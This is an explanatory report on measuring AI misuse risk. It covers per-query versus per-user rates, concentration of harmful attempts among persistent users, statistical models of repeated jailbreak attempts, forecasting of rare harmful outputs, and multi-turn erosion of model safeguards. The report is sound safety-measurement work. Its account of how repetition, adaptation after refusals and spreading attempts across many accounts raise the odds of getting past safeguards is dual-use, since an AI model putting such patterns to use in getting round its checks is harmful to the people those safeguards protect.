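# Misuse risk per user and per query when a few users make most harmful attempts

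## Counting queries, accounts and people

Misuse risk is the risk that someone deliberately uses an AI model to cause harm, for instance by having it write malware or explain how to make a poison gas. Most published numbers on it concern language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and most of those numbers give the share of harmful queries that got a harmful answer. But some people send far more queries than others. If a few users send most of the harmful queries, the share of queries that get a harmful answer can be very different from the share of users who get one, and a developer who looks at only one of these may misjudge how likely it is that somebody gets dangerous help.

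### What a safety test counts

In this report, a harmful attempt, or attempt for short, is one query meant to obtain harmful help from a model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses "misuse attempt" only for a project on which a novice spends more than two weeks, which could easily contain hundreds of queries.

Developers train their models to decline such queries, and a response that does so is called a refusal. Refusal training is rarely the only protection. The hypothetical developer that Clymer and colleagues describe also runs classifiers, which are programs that screen each request and answer, and it suspends and then bans accounts that keep sending suspicious requests. A jailbreak is a prompt crafted to get past these safeguards and obtain what the model would normally refuse. In many attempts, the user simply asks without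 using a jailbreak.

Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacks judged to have worked. The judge can be a person, a program that looks for refusal phrases, or another language model, and this choice can affect the rate more than anything else does. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, scored one family of attacks at 96.0% when the judge only checked that no refusal phrase appeared, and at 2.7% when a language model rated how specific and convincing the answer was. Many of the responses had avoided the refusal phrases without answering the request.

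The denominator is also easy to misread. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the attack success rate is a share of goals, where a goal is the underlying harmful request. A tester may allow one try per goal or several hundred, and in the second case the goal usually counts as met if any try works. In one published comparison they examine, one method scored 89% and another 31% against the same model, but the first had 392 responses per goal to choose from and the second had one. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a 1% chance per try becomes about 60% over 90 tries. The attack success rate is a per-query rate in the strict sense only when each goal gets one try. A per-query rate is a share of queries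 or conversations, so a user who sends more counts for more.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call *p* the elicitation probability, which is the chance that one fixed query draws out a given harmful behaviour when the model answers it once. It is often small but not zero, even for queries the model nearly always refuses, so a model that refuses a query once may comply when asked again. For *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), researchers put 313 harmful requests to several models 10,000 times each, with no jailbreak. For one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer rose from 1.6% with a single answer per request to 74.0% with 10,000.

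*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a representative jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium that publishes standard tests for AI systems. The benchmark gave eight models 264 prompts covering eleven kinds of hazard, first plainly and then with jailbreaks applied. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without jailbreaks to 18.65% with them. The benchmark scores one prompt and one response at a time, and the model has no memory of anything earlier.

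Researchers have good reasons to count this way. The harmful goal is the same with and without the jailbreak, so a change in the score reflects the jailbreak, and other teams can run the same prompts on other models. The judge needs to assess only the response, not the sender's intent. A laboratory also has no users to count. However, the design leaves out multi-turn conversations, including those in which a person tries again after a refusal.

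Such a score also doesn't measure how often harmful queries arrive. OpenAI warns in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that error rates on its own test sets do not represent average traffic, because its testers picked cases likely to go wrong. Test sets are also small. According to Jones and colleagues, they typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use receive billions a day.

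### From queries to the people behind them

Measuring how a model is used requires choosing what to count. A query is a single message to the model, and a conversation is a series of messages and replies. Often a query makes sense only within its conversation. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "10 more" after asking for cultural activities to do with teenagers. The study's software therefore used up to ten earlier messages as context when classifying each one. A harmful query can also look innocent out of context, so a count of harmful queries depends partly on how much of the conversation is examined.

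The same study happens to contain both ways of weighting people. From about 130,000 ChatGPT users, the researchers drew one sample by conversation, in which each user appears in proportion to how much they send, and a second sample by user, with at most six messages from anyone. A share computed on the first sample is close to a per-query rate. A per-user rate is a share counted over users, each counted once however much they send, and the second sample comes nearer to that. (Neither sample is much use for studying misuse, since the researchers excluded users whose accounts OpenAI had banned.)

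"User" is an imprecise term because a company sees accounts, not people. An account here means a login or an API key, the credential that lets software call the model directly. Chatterji and colleagues count 700 million weekly users in July 2025 and say in a footnote that accounts somewhat outnumber people, since one person may have two email addresses or clear their browser's cookies. The difference hardly matters for ordinary use.

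An actor is the person or group behind one or more accounts, and for misuse, the number of accounts can be far larger than the number of actors. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to three AI laboratories, which were using the answers from Anthropic's model to train their own. Copying a product is a different offence from seeking harmful help, but the counting problem is the same, since counting accounts gives about 24,000 users and counting actors gives three. Anthropic adds that a single network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts, and that a new account replaced each one Anthropic banned. The company's reports on abuse, such as *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), assign case labels to actors.

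One account can also represent many people, because a firm that builds an app on a model may send the queries of thousands of customers through one organisation's account. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for such firms, recommends attaching a stable identifier to each customer so that OpenAI can block one person instead of everybody. The identifiers are optional, but if a firm has not set them up, OpenAI may respond to suspicious traffic by temporarily cutting off the whole organisation from its cybersecurity models.

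Misuse seems less concentrated than it is when one actor spreads attempts over many accounts, because each account looks like a separate light user. It seems more concentrated when an app's customers share one API key, because their combined attempts look like those of a single heavy offender. Published shares of "users" are usually best read as shares of accounts, which may understate or overstate the concentration among people by an unknown amount.

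### An invented population

This example uses invented numbers and, for simplicity, treats each user as one person with one account. A model has 100,000 users, who send 1,000,000 queries in some period. Of these queries, 1,000 are harmful attempts. One user sends 900 of them, and 100 other users send one each. Five attempts succeed, all from the user who sends 900.

The distribution of attempts here is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few people account for much of the total. Wealth is distributed this way too, unlike height, where no one is tall enough to shift a city's average. The average number of attempts describes nobody in this case, since the 101 people who tried made 9.9 attempts each on average, but every one of them made either one attempt or 900.

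| Figure | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful share of all queries | 1,000 of 1,000,000 = 0.1% | How much harmful traffic do moderators face? |
| Share of users who tried | 101 of 100,000 ≈ 0.1% | How many offenders are there? |
| Share of attempts that succeeded | 5 of 1,000 = 0.5% | How well does the safeguard hold against one attempt? |
| Share of those who tried who succeeded | 1 of 101 ≈ 1% | How often does a person who tries get through? |
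| Top share, the part of all attempts that comes from the most active user | 900 of 1,000 = 90% | How much of the harmful traffic depends on one person? |

The first two figures agree only by coincidence. The per-query rate equals the per-user rate multiplied by the average number of attempts per person who tried, then divided by the average number of queries per user. Here that is 0.101% × 9.9 ÷ 10, and the last two numbers nearly cancel, which they may not do in real data. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, but only 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures concern distress rather than misuse, but they are a rare case of a company publishing both rates for the same thing. Their ratio implies that the average affected user sent about a seventh as many such messages as the average user sent messages of any kind. Chatterji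 and colleagues report 18 billion weekly messages for July 2025, or about 26 per user, so an affected user would have sent roughly four such messages a week. The published rates are so heavily rounded that the true number could be anywhere from two to six.

The per-user and per-query rates together don't show how concentrated the attempts are. Both would still be 0.1% if each of the 101 people had made about ten attempts. The formula uses only the average number of attempts per person, which is 9.9 whether the attempts are spread evenly or one person makes most of them. Measuring the concentration requires the distribution of attempts across people, or at least the share made by the most active ones.

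The 0.5% is the closest figure in the table to a benchmark score, but one person made nine-tenths of the attempts in its denominator, so it mostly measures how well the safeguard held up against that person's methods. The other hundred users made one attempt each and all failed, which doesn't show that they were less skilled. A safeguard that let through one attempt in 200, whoever sent it, would still stop all hundred of those attempts about 61% of the time.

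The risk added by a heavy user's five successes also depends on uplift, which is how much a model raises an actor's chance of causing harm above what it would be without the model. If the five answers say much the same thing, the user may be hardly closer to causing harm after the fifth than after the first. For most purposes, the five successes are best counted as one person obtaining harmful help.

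Suppose the developer bans the heavy user at the outset. Attempts fall by 90%, from 1,000 to 100, and the harmful share of queries drops from 0.1% to about 0.01%. A moderation team would be right to call this a great success, since most of its workload is gone. But the number of people who tried falls only from 101 to 100, so the ban does little for anyone worried about how many users are willing to seek harmful help. In this example the ban also prevents all five successes, but only because it comes before the first. If the ban came after the fifth, the heavy user would still have the answers, even though later traffic figures would show the same drop.

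The chance that some actor succeeds is the hardest thing to read off the table. The figure of 1 in 101 is an average over the people who tried, and it can sound reassuring even though one of them succeeded. The chance that someone would succeed depended on how many people tried, how often each returned after a refusal, and whether their later attempts were any better than their first. The heavy user is persistent, meaning that they keep making harmful attempts after refusals, and logs of real use suggest that a few such users can send a large part of the harmful traffic. If the same 1,000 attempts had come from 1,000 people trying once each, and five had still succeeded, the harmful share of queries and the share of attempts that succeeded would be the same, but five people would hold harmful answers instead of one. Which of the two populations should worry a developer more, and how much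 does the answer depend on who the persistent users are?

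## When concentration changes the chance that someone succeeds

A thousand attempts carry the same risk that somebody gets a harmful answer whether they come from a thousand people or a hundred, as long as three conditions hold. Every attempt must have the same chance of success, the attempts must be independent (the outcome of one doesn't affect the outcome of another), and a single success must be enough to cause the harm. Real users can violate all three conditions, and some violations raise the risk while others lower it.

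### When only the total counts

The formula for repeated tries at one request also applies to a user's attempts. If each of a user's *n* attempts succeeds independently with chance *p*, they all fail with chance (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the user succeeds at least once with chance 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If there are several users, with *n*₁ attempts from the first, *n*₂ from the second, and so on, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*₁ × (1 − *p*)^*n*₂ × …. Since the exponents add up, this equals (1 − *p*)^*N*, where *N* is the total number of attempts. The chance that at least one user succeeds is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, however the attempts are divided among users.

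If 10,000 users each make one attempt with a success probability of *p* = 0.001, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or about 99.995%. The chance is the same if one user makes 5,000 attempts and another 5,000 users make one each. The division among users also makes no difference when success is less certain. At the same *p*, 1,000 attempts give a 63% chance however they are divided.

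The result also holds if a developer doesn't know *p* but thinks it is the same for everybody. Suppose *p* could be 0.01% or 1%. For each possible value, the chance that someone succeeds depends only on *N*, so the average over the possible values does too.

Concentration reduces the expected number of people who succeed. If 10,000 users make one attempt each, 10 of them succeed on average. In the concentrated population, an average of 5 of the 5,000 light users succeed, and the heavy user adds at most one more, however many harmful answers they collect. The heavy user has a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.999^5,000) of succeeding at least once, so the expected total is about 6 people. The expected number of successful attempts is still 10, but about four of those are repeat successes by the heavy user. If each person with a harmful answer is a separate danger, the concentrated population is safer.

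### When harm takes several successes

Some harmful projects, such as the two-week projects that Clymer and colleagues consider, need more than one answer, and a user who gets only one might be no closer to finishing. Suppose that harm requires five successes by the same person. The table keeps the 10,000 attempts and the 0.001 chance of success, and varies only who makes the attempts.

| Who makes the 10,000 attempts | Expected number of successful users | Chance that some user succeeds at least five times |
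|---|---|---|
| 10,000 users, 1 each | 10 | 0 |
| 100 users, 100 each | 9.5 | 0.0007% |
| 10 users, 1,000 each | 6.3 | 3.6% |
| 1 user with 5,000, and 5,000 users with 1 each | 6.0 | 56% |
| 1 user with 10,000 | 1 | 97% |

The chance of at least one success is above 99.99% in every row, so it doesn't distinguish these populations. The third and fourth rows have nearly the same number of successful users but very different chances that a single user succeeds five times. A user with 1,000 attempts can expect one success and is unlikely to get five, while the user with 5,000 attempts can expect five. Concentration matters most when it raises a user's expected number of successes to the number the harm requires.

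The 56% overstates the user's chance of completing a project that needs five different answers, because it counts any five successes, including five versions of the same answer. The table also assumes that users don't share what they learn. If one actor controls all 10,000 accounts in the first row, the last row describes the risk.

### When some users have better odds than others

People differ a great deal in how well they can get a model to do what they want. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (2025) describes a contest in attacking AI systems that drew 504 registrants, of whom 217 solved at least one of the 11 tasks and 72 solved all of them. Some of the others may never have tried, which would exaggerate the differences in ability, but even among the 217, only a third solved every task. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a contest in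 which participants worked with AI. Of those who reported no expertise in either AI or such contests, 85% completed at most one challenge, while 91% of those who knew AI but had little contest expertise completed several. Neither contest involved real misuse, but skill probably matters for misuse too.

A common way to describe unequal chances of success is the beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/(α + β). Beta(0.1, 9.9) has a mean of 1%, but about 82% of users are below that, and the median user's chance is roughly 1 in 16,000. The mean is higher because a minority of users have a much better chance than the rest.

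Give every user 500 attempts. If each has a fixed 1% chance per attempt, 99.3% of them succeed at least once. If their odds follow Beta(0.1, 9.9), only about 33% do, although the average odds are the same. The chance that a randomly chosen user fails *n* times in a row is a product of *n* fractions:

β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + *n* − 1)/(α + β + *n* − 1)

*When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) uses a product of this form for language models' repeated attempts at mathematics problems. Each fraction is the chance that the next attempt fails, given that all the earlier ones did. In the example, the first attempt succeeds with chance 0.1/10, or 1%. After ten failures the chance is 0.1/20, or 0.5%, and after 490 failures it is 0.1/500, or 0.02%. The chance falls even though no individual user gets worse, because users with good odds tend to succeed early, and those still failing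 are increasingly users whose chance was always low.

Fertility researchers use the same model for couples trying to conceive. *A comparison of the beta‐geometric model with landmarking for dynamic prediction* explains that the model gives each couple a fixed chance of conceiving per menstrual cycle, and that these chances vary between couples following a beta distribution. The average chance among couples still trying therefore falls from one cycle to the next, even though each couple's chance stays the same.

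The general reason is that 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts, flattens out as *p* rises. A user who makes 500 attempts with a 1% chance each will almost certainly succeed, so raising that chance to 2% adds almost nothing, while lowering it to zero for another such user removes a near-certain success. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) makes this point with Jensen's inequality, which implies that putting the average per-attempt chance into the formula can overstate the average chance of success over many attempts.

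The next table shows the chance that anyone succeeds in 500 attempts, if a user's odds of success are unrelated to how many attempts they make.

| Who makes the 500 attempts | Everyone's odds are 1% | Odds vary as Beta(0.1, 9.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 users, 1 each | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 10 users, 50 each | 99.3% | 84% |
| 1 user with 500 | 99.3% | 33% |

Here concentration greatly lowers the risk. Five hundred people will probably include several with good odds, whereas one person picked at random probably has poor odds on all 500 attempts. This happens because the odds differ between users. If the same beta curve described a developer's uncertainty about a single *p* that all users shared, every row of the last column would be 33%.

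Published tests show the same shortfall against the simple formula. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the security firm Gray Swan found that a single strong prompt injection (an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads) succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time. At least one attack succeeded 33.6% of the time in ten attempts and 63% of the time in a hundred. If every attempt had the same 4.7% chance, those figures would have been about 38% and 99%. For the later Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat gives 17.8% for a single attempt in one setting without safeguards and 78.6% by the 200th, where equal odds would have made success almost certain. Learning by the attackers can't explain the gap, because it would have made the figures rise faster than equal odds imply. The most likely explanation is that some attacks or scenarios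 were much harder than others. These differences are between tasks, so they don't show how much people differ.

The risk from repeated tries can change even when the average success rate does not. Chouldechova and colleagues gave 100 harmful prompts to two older models under 49 sampling settings. The share that succeeded on a single try stayed near 20% under most settings, but the share that succeeded at least once in 49 tries varied, because the settings changed how many prompts had almost no chance of succeeding.

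### Why the odds near zero decide the long run

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out what unequal odds do to success over very many tries. They started from a puzzle. On a single problem with fixed odds, the chance of having failed every time shrinks exponentially, by the same factor with each further try. Yet two earlier groups, one working on mathematics problems and the other on jailbreaks, had found that the average over a whole test set improved much more slowly. It followed a power law, in which each *tenfold* increase in tries shrinks the shortfall by the same factor. (The shortfall here is the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which is close to the share of unsolved problems once that share is small.)

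How quickly the shortfall shrinks depends on the density of the odds, meaning how thickly the problems cluster around each value of *p*. Suppose that near zero the density is approximately *C* × *p*^(*b* − 1), where *C* and *b* are positive constants. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that for a large number of tries *k*, the shortfall is then about *C* × Γ(*b*) × *k*^(−*b*), where Γ(*b*), a value of the gamma function, is also a constant. They also prove the converse: under mild conditions, a power law with exponent *b* requires a density of that shape near zero. For each problem, the chance that every try fails falls exponentially with *k*. But some problems always have a *p* so small that *k* tries barely reduce that chance, and when *k* is large, these problems account for nearly all of the remaining shortfall. A small *b* means that many problems have a *p* close to zero, so the shortfall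 shrinks slowly.

For a beta distribution, *b* equals α, so the invented users above have *b* = 0.1. If each of them made 5,000 attempts instead of 500, the share who never succeed would fall only from 67% to 53%.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked the idea on 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful prompts. The exception was Llama 3 8B, a small open model, for which average success rose faster than any power law. The attacks worked on every prompt within the permitted number of tries, so no cluster of near-impossible prompts slowed the average down.

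Several of the same researchers later showed that the paper's curve-fitting method, which sorted the estimated chances of success into bins, put too much weight near zero (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025, *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*). They instead fit a beta-binomial model, in which each problem's chance of success comes from a beta distribution and determines how many successes to expect. Using 10,000 tries across a whole test set, this model predicted the results of 10,000 tries *per problem* better than the older methods did.

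Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, applied a beta-binomial model to 159 harmful requests. They used 100 tries at each request to predict the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000 tries, and their predictions were off by 1.7 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which compounds each request's observed success rate, was off by 12.0 points. In one case the true figure was 92.6%, the beta-binomial prediction was 89.4% and the simpler method's was 77.2%. The simpler method's predictions are too low because it assigns zero probability of success to any request that failed all 100 tries. In the 500-attempt example, by contrast, compounding one average for everybody gave a figure far too high.

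Feng and colleagues also found that one attack method did worse than another on the first try but better by the fifteenth, so a one-try test can rank attack methods in the wrong order. Researchers disagree about how far such forecasts hold. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that success over repeated attempts does not follow a clean power law.

All of these results concern problems or prompts, so extending them to users is an analogy. It puts a user in the place of a mathematics problem, but a user can give up after three failures or ask a friend for help. Schaeffer and colleagues also suspect that power laws appear partly because test designers choose problems with a good spread of difficulty, whereas nobody designs the population of malicious users. Feng and colleagues come a little closer to real traffic with a trial in which some requests got more tries than others, but no request got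 more than twice the average, which is far less concentrated than one user making nine-tenths of all attempts.

Part of the analogy seems sound. If many persistent users have almost no chance of success per attempt, most of their extra attempts add little risk, and the size of that group matters more than the average odds. The group's size is also hard to measure. Kazdan and colleagues point out that distinguishing a problem with 25% odds from one with 75% odds hardly helps predict success over many tries. A developer would likewise need to study the users who nearly always fail, and to distinguish one chance in a thousand from one in a million.

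### When users learn from failure

So far, we have assumed that each user's odds of success stay the same from one attempt to the next. Kazdan and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and exclude methods in which each attempt builds on the last. But people who are refused will often try to work out what went wrong.

Suppose a user's first attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and each failure adds 0.1 percentage points until the chance reaches 1% on the tenth attempt and stays there. Over 100 attempts, this user has about a 62% chance of succeeding at least once. If 100 users make one attempt each, the chance that at least one succeeds is under 10%. Concentrating the attempts in one user therefore raises the chance of at least one success more than sixfold, and a test that gives every request one fresh try would miss this increase. In tests of two frontier models by AI4I (2026), an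 Italian research institute, nearly all confirmed successes came from attempts that adapted to refusals, mostly within one or two revisions.

The best evidence on how many persistent people learn in this way comes from outside AI. In *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019) traced repeated attempts by scientists applying for grants from the US National Institutes of Health, by founders of start-ups, and by 3,178 terrorist organisations. They counted a terrorist attack as a success if it killed at least one person. They compared the first attempt in a run of failures with the second-to-last. If success were pure luck, the two should be about equally good. The later attempts were better in all three groups, though the difference for start-ups fell just short of statistical significance.

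Yin and colleagues found more very long runs of failure than luck alone would produce, even though learning should make such runs shorter. Unequal odds could explain the long runs, as in the beta example, but not why the same person's later attempts improved. Yin and colleagues' explanation is that some people build on what they have already tried, while others keep starting again. People who eventually succeeded had improved by their second attempt, unlike those who never succeeded, although both groups had failed about the same number of times.

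If misuse works similarly, the number of attempts is a poor predictor of who is about to succeed, and the change from one attempt to the next is a better one. It may well not, since a grant application takes months and a query takes seconds. Models that follow an actor's work over time can represent such progress more naturally than a formula that counts attempts.

### When persistence goes with skill or severity

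Medical statisticians call the remaining complication informative cluster size. A patient may enter the same trial several times, once for each episode of an illness, so researchers can average over episodes or over patients. *Methods for Observed-Cluster Inference When Cluster Size Is Informative* explains that the two averages generally differ when the outcome is related to how many observations each patient contributes. For misuse, the average chance of success per attempt equals the average per user plus a correction. The correction is the covariance between a user's chance of success and their number of attempts, divided by the mean number of attempts per user. It is zero if persistent users are as likely as others to succeed on each attempt.

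Comparisons between safeguards are somewhat more reliable. *Re-randomisation trials in multi-episode settings* shows that for a simple measure such as a difference in risk, the effect per episode and the effect per patient should agree unless the treatment works differently for patients with many episodes. By the same reasoning, a new filter that halves the average chance of success per attempt should also halve the average chance per user, unless it works better or worse against persistent users, as it well might if they are the ones who adapt.

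The users who make the most attempts may also be the most skilled. Imagine 9,000 casual users who make one attempt each with a 0.01% chance of success, and one skilled user who makes 100 attempts with a 2% chance each. The average success rate over all 9,100 attempts is about 0.03%. Compounding that average over all the attempts correctly gives a 95% chance that somebody succeeds. But compounding it over the skilled user's 100 attempts gives only 3%, when that user's real chance is 87%. If the casual users are merely curious and the skilled one is planning an attack, the skilled user's chance is the one that matters, and the per-query average badly underestimates it. The average over a test set can mislead in a similar way when one query is far riskier than the rest, so some forecasts made before release try to estimate the risk of the riskiest query directly.

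Persistence can also be a sign of poor odds, because people who get what they want may stop. Suppose one user has a 10% chance of success per attempt, another has a 0.1% chance, and both continue until they first succeed. On average, they need 10 and 1,000 attempts. That is about two successes in 1,010 attempts, a per-query rate of 0.2%, even though both users succeeded. A ban that stopped the second user before they succeeded would change both the per-user and per-query success rates.

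A per-query success rate can make the danger look larger or smaller than it is, and a developer can't tell which from the number of attempts alone. Developers overestimate the danger if they compound the rate over the attempts of a persistent user with below-average odds, or if they count every success as a different person. They underestimate it if the persistent user is more skilled than most, gets better after refusals, or can combine several answers into one project. Suppose two populations each make 1,000 attempts and have five successes, but the successes are spread across five users in the first and belong to a single user in the second. The first is worse if any single answer is enough to do harm, while the second is worse if the harm takes all five answers or if that single user is the only one who would act on them.

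## What tests before release can and cannot show

Before release, a developer can use only test queries and testers to judge what will happen when millions of people use the model. If real queries resemble the test queries, statistical methods can forecast well beyond the test. Forecasting from a few hundred testers to a large population of users is harder, partly because each tester's attempts tend to be similar and the heaviest user in a large population may do things that no tester did.

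### Forecasting the riskiest query

An ordinary test gives the model each query once and records whether the answer was harmful. It can't distinguish a query that works one time in a thousand from one that works one time in a billion, since both will almost certainly fail. Jones and colleagues instead estimate the probability that each test query elicits a harmful answer, and use the highest of these probabilities to forecast the highest in a much larger set of queries.

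They forecast two main quantities. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among *n* queries. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each of the *n* queries once, which is 1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ). Aggregate risk can be high even when worst-query risk is tiny. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the aggregate risk is 63%.

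The method converts each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, implies that for many distributions, a plot of the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score against that score is close to a straight line for the highest scores. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set. To forecast the worst of 100,000 queries, they extend the line to the score that only one query in 100,000 should exceed, and convert that score back into a probability.

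The line means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −log *p* by the same factor, where *p* is the riskiest query's chance of working. In an invented example, the riskiest query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of working and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-a-thousand chance, so −log *p* (base 10) halves from 6 to 3. If it keeps halving, the riskiest query in 10,000 works about 3% of the time and the riskiest in 100,000 about 18% of the time. A test that asked each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have found nothing.

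The same example shows how easily the forecast can change. If the riskiest of the 1,000 queries had a one-in-ten-thousand chance instead, a line through the two points would put the chance for the riskiest of 100,000 below 2%. Using ten points makes the line somewhat more stable, but its slope can still be off by chance, depending on which test queries are drawn.

To test the method on misuse, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training wrote 100,000 queries about each, and the researchers dropped any that already contained the answer. They then used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for four Anthropic models. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous because they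 give developers false reassurance. The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler baseline that fits a log-normal distribution to all the test queries and so relies mostly on the ordinary ones.

The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were off by less than a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by a factor of thousands on average. The typical error fell from a factor of about 100 with 100 test queries to about 20 with 1,000. In absolute terms, the errors averaged less than two percentage points because most of the probabilities were tiny. Forecasts of aggregate risk from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20, compared with more than 300 for the log-normal baseline.

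Most of these results concern the probability that the model produces one particular sentence containing a key fact, which is quick to compute but only a proxy for useful help. In a smaller trial on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked whether a key term appeared in them. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

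For misuse by persistent users, the forecast's assumptions matter more than its error rates. One set of instructions produced all the queries about a substance, each written independently of the others, and the simulated deployment was a larger sample from the same distribution. The simulated adversaries therefore do not adapt, though Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real ones may adjust their queries to the model. The forecast may be too high for a user who sends 5,000 small variations on one idea, because these explore much less than 5,000 independent queries would. It may be far too low for a user who learns from refusals, since each new query is more likely to succeed than the last.

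### Replacing queries with users

A user-level version of this method would score each user by the chance that they get what they want over all their attempts. Aggregate risk would have the same form, with users in place of queries, and the ten highest scores would belong to the ten most dangerous users in the test.

Estimating misuse risk per user takes more than a list of the user's queries, because what a user sends next depends on the model's last answer. A researcher would need to know how many attempts each user is willing to make, when they give up, and how a refusal changes the next attempt. They would also need to repeat each user's whole run many times. A model can answer the same query 10,000 times without remembering any of them, but a person who has broken a safeguard once can't repeat the run without that experience.

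Scoring users instead of queries would also leave far less data. The ten highest scores among 1,000 queries are the top 1%, but the ten highest among the 183 active testers in one of Anthropic's larger programmes would be the top 5%. The top 5% is not very extreme, and a real deployment could have many thousands of malicious users.

Jones and colleagues come closest to comparing users in an experiment where two language models write harmful queries. One model was cheaper and the other wrote better queries. The forecasts correctly identified which would find the riskier query for a fixed budget 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the more frequent winner. Where the two differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. Neither model was shown the target model's answers, so the experiment still compares two fixed sets of queries.

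Simulated users can respond to answers, and researchers can restart them at will. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had one copy of a language model play a user who keeps pursuing one harmful goal, and a second copy play the assistant. They tested three models that anyone can download, using one opening request for specialised medical advice and another about weapons. An automated classifier labelled every response safe or unsafe.

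The first response was safe 85% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the request. By the sixth response the range was 38% to 61%, and by the 51st it was 15% to 44%. On the weapons request, none of the three models gave an unsafe first response, yet between 39% and 48% of their sixth responses were unsafe. A test with a single try would have given all three a perfect score on that request. (The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. In the experiment that followed every branch of the shorter conversations, each model gave only 20 first responses per request, and 20 safe responses in a row are compatible with an unsafe rate of up to about 14%.)

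In the long conversations, the assistant's responses kept getting worse even as the classifier labelled a growing share of the simulated user's messages safe. This suggests that the user didn't simply become more aggressive, although a message can be labelled safe while still pursuing a harmful goal indirectly. Salmani and Lewis think earlier concessions that remain in the conversation may encourage later ones, but they didn't isolate the cause.

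Salmani and Lewis's simulated user carries on after an unsafe response, so many late responses follow an earlier success, whereas a real user who already had the answer might have stopped. Their figures are therefore not the chance that a user who has failed fifty times succeeds on the next attempt, though they are easy to misread that way. They also used only two requests, fairly small models and a single automated judge, and they present the work as a proof of concept. It is good evidence that treating attempts as independent can fail badly, but we can't infer much from it about how often that happens with the large commercial models most people use, which often have further safeguards.

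### Small samples of users

Even if testers behaved exactly like real users, a small group of them would probably not include anyone like the heaviest user in a large population. Suppose the share of users who make more than *x* attempts is *C* × *x*^(−1.5) for large *x*, where *C* is a constant. This is a power-law tail. Among *N* users, the heaviest typically makes about the number of attempts that only one user in *N* exceeds, so *N* × *C* × *x*^(−1.5) = 1, which gives *x* = (*C* × *N*)^(2/3). Going from 1,000 users to 1,000,000 multiplies *N* by 1,000 and therefore multiplies the heaviest user's attempts by 1,000^(2/3), or 100. (The exponent 1.5 describes the chance of exceeding a given size. The density of the same distribution has exponent 2.5, and confusing the two would give a very different answer.)

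So if the heaviest of 1,000 testers made 50 attempts, the heaviest of a million users would make about 5,000. If each attempt has a fixed one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the heaviest user's chance of succeeding at least once rises from 5% to 99%. The increase in attempts would be much smaller if the distribution had a thinner tail. With an exponential distribution, for example, the heaviest user in a million would make only about twice as many attempts as the heaviest in a thousand.

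The heaviest user's share of all attempts falls as the population grows, even though that user's number of attempts rises. With an exponent of 1.5, the average number of attempts per user settles down in larger populations, so total attempts rise about 1,000-fold while the heaviest user's rise 100-fold. That user's share therefore falls to about a tenth of what it was. A small beta test can overstate how much of the harmful traffic comes from one user and badly understate how many attempts that user will make.

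These calculations don't give a developer a dependable number. The factor of 100 becomes about 316 with an exponent of 1.2 and about 32 with an exponent of 2, and a thousand testers won't include enough heavy users to tell these exponents apart. The heaviest user's count also varies a lot between samples, and with an exponent of 1.5 its 90th percentile is nearly eight times its 10th. Usage limits and bans cap the attempts from any single account, though not necessarily from an actor with many accounts.

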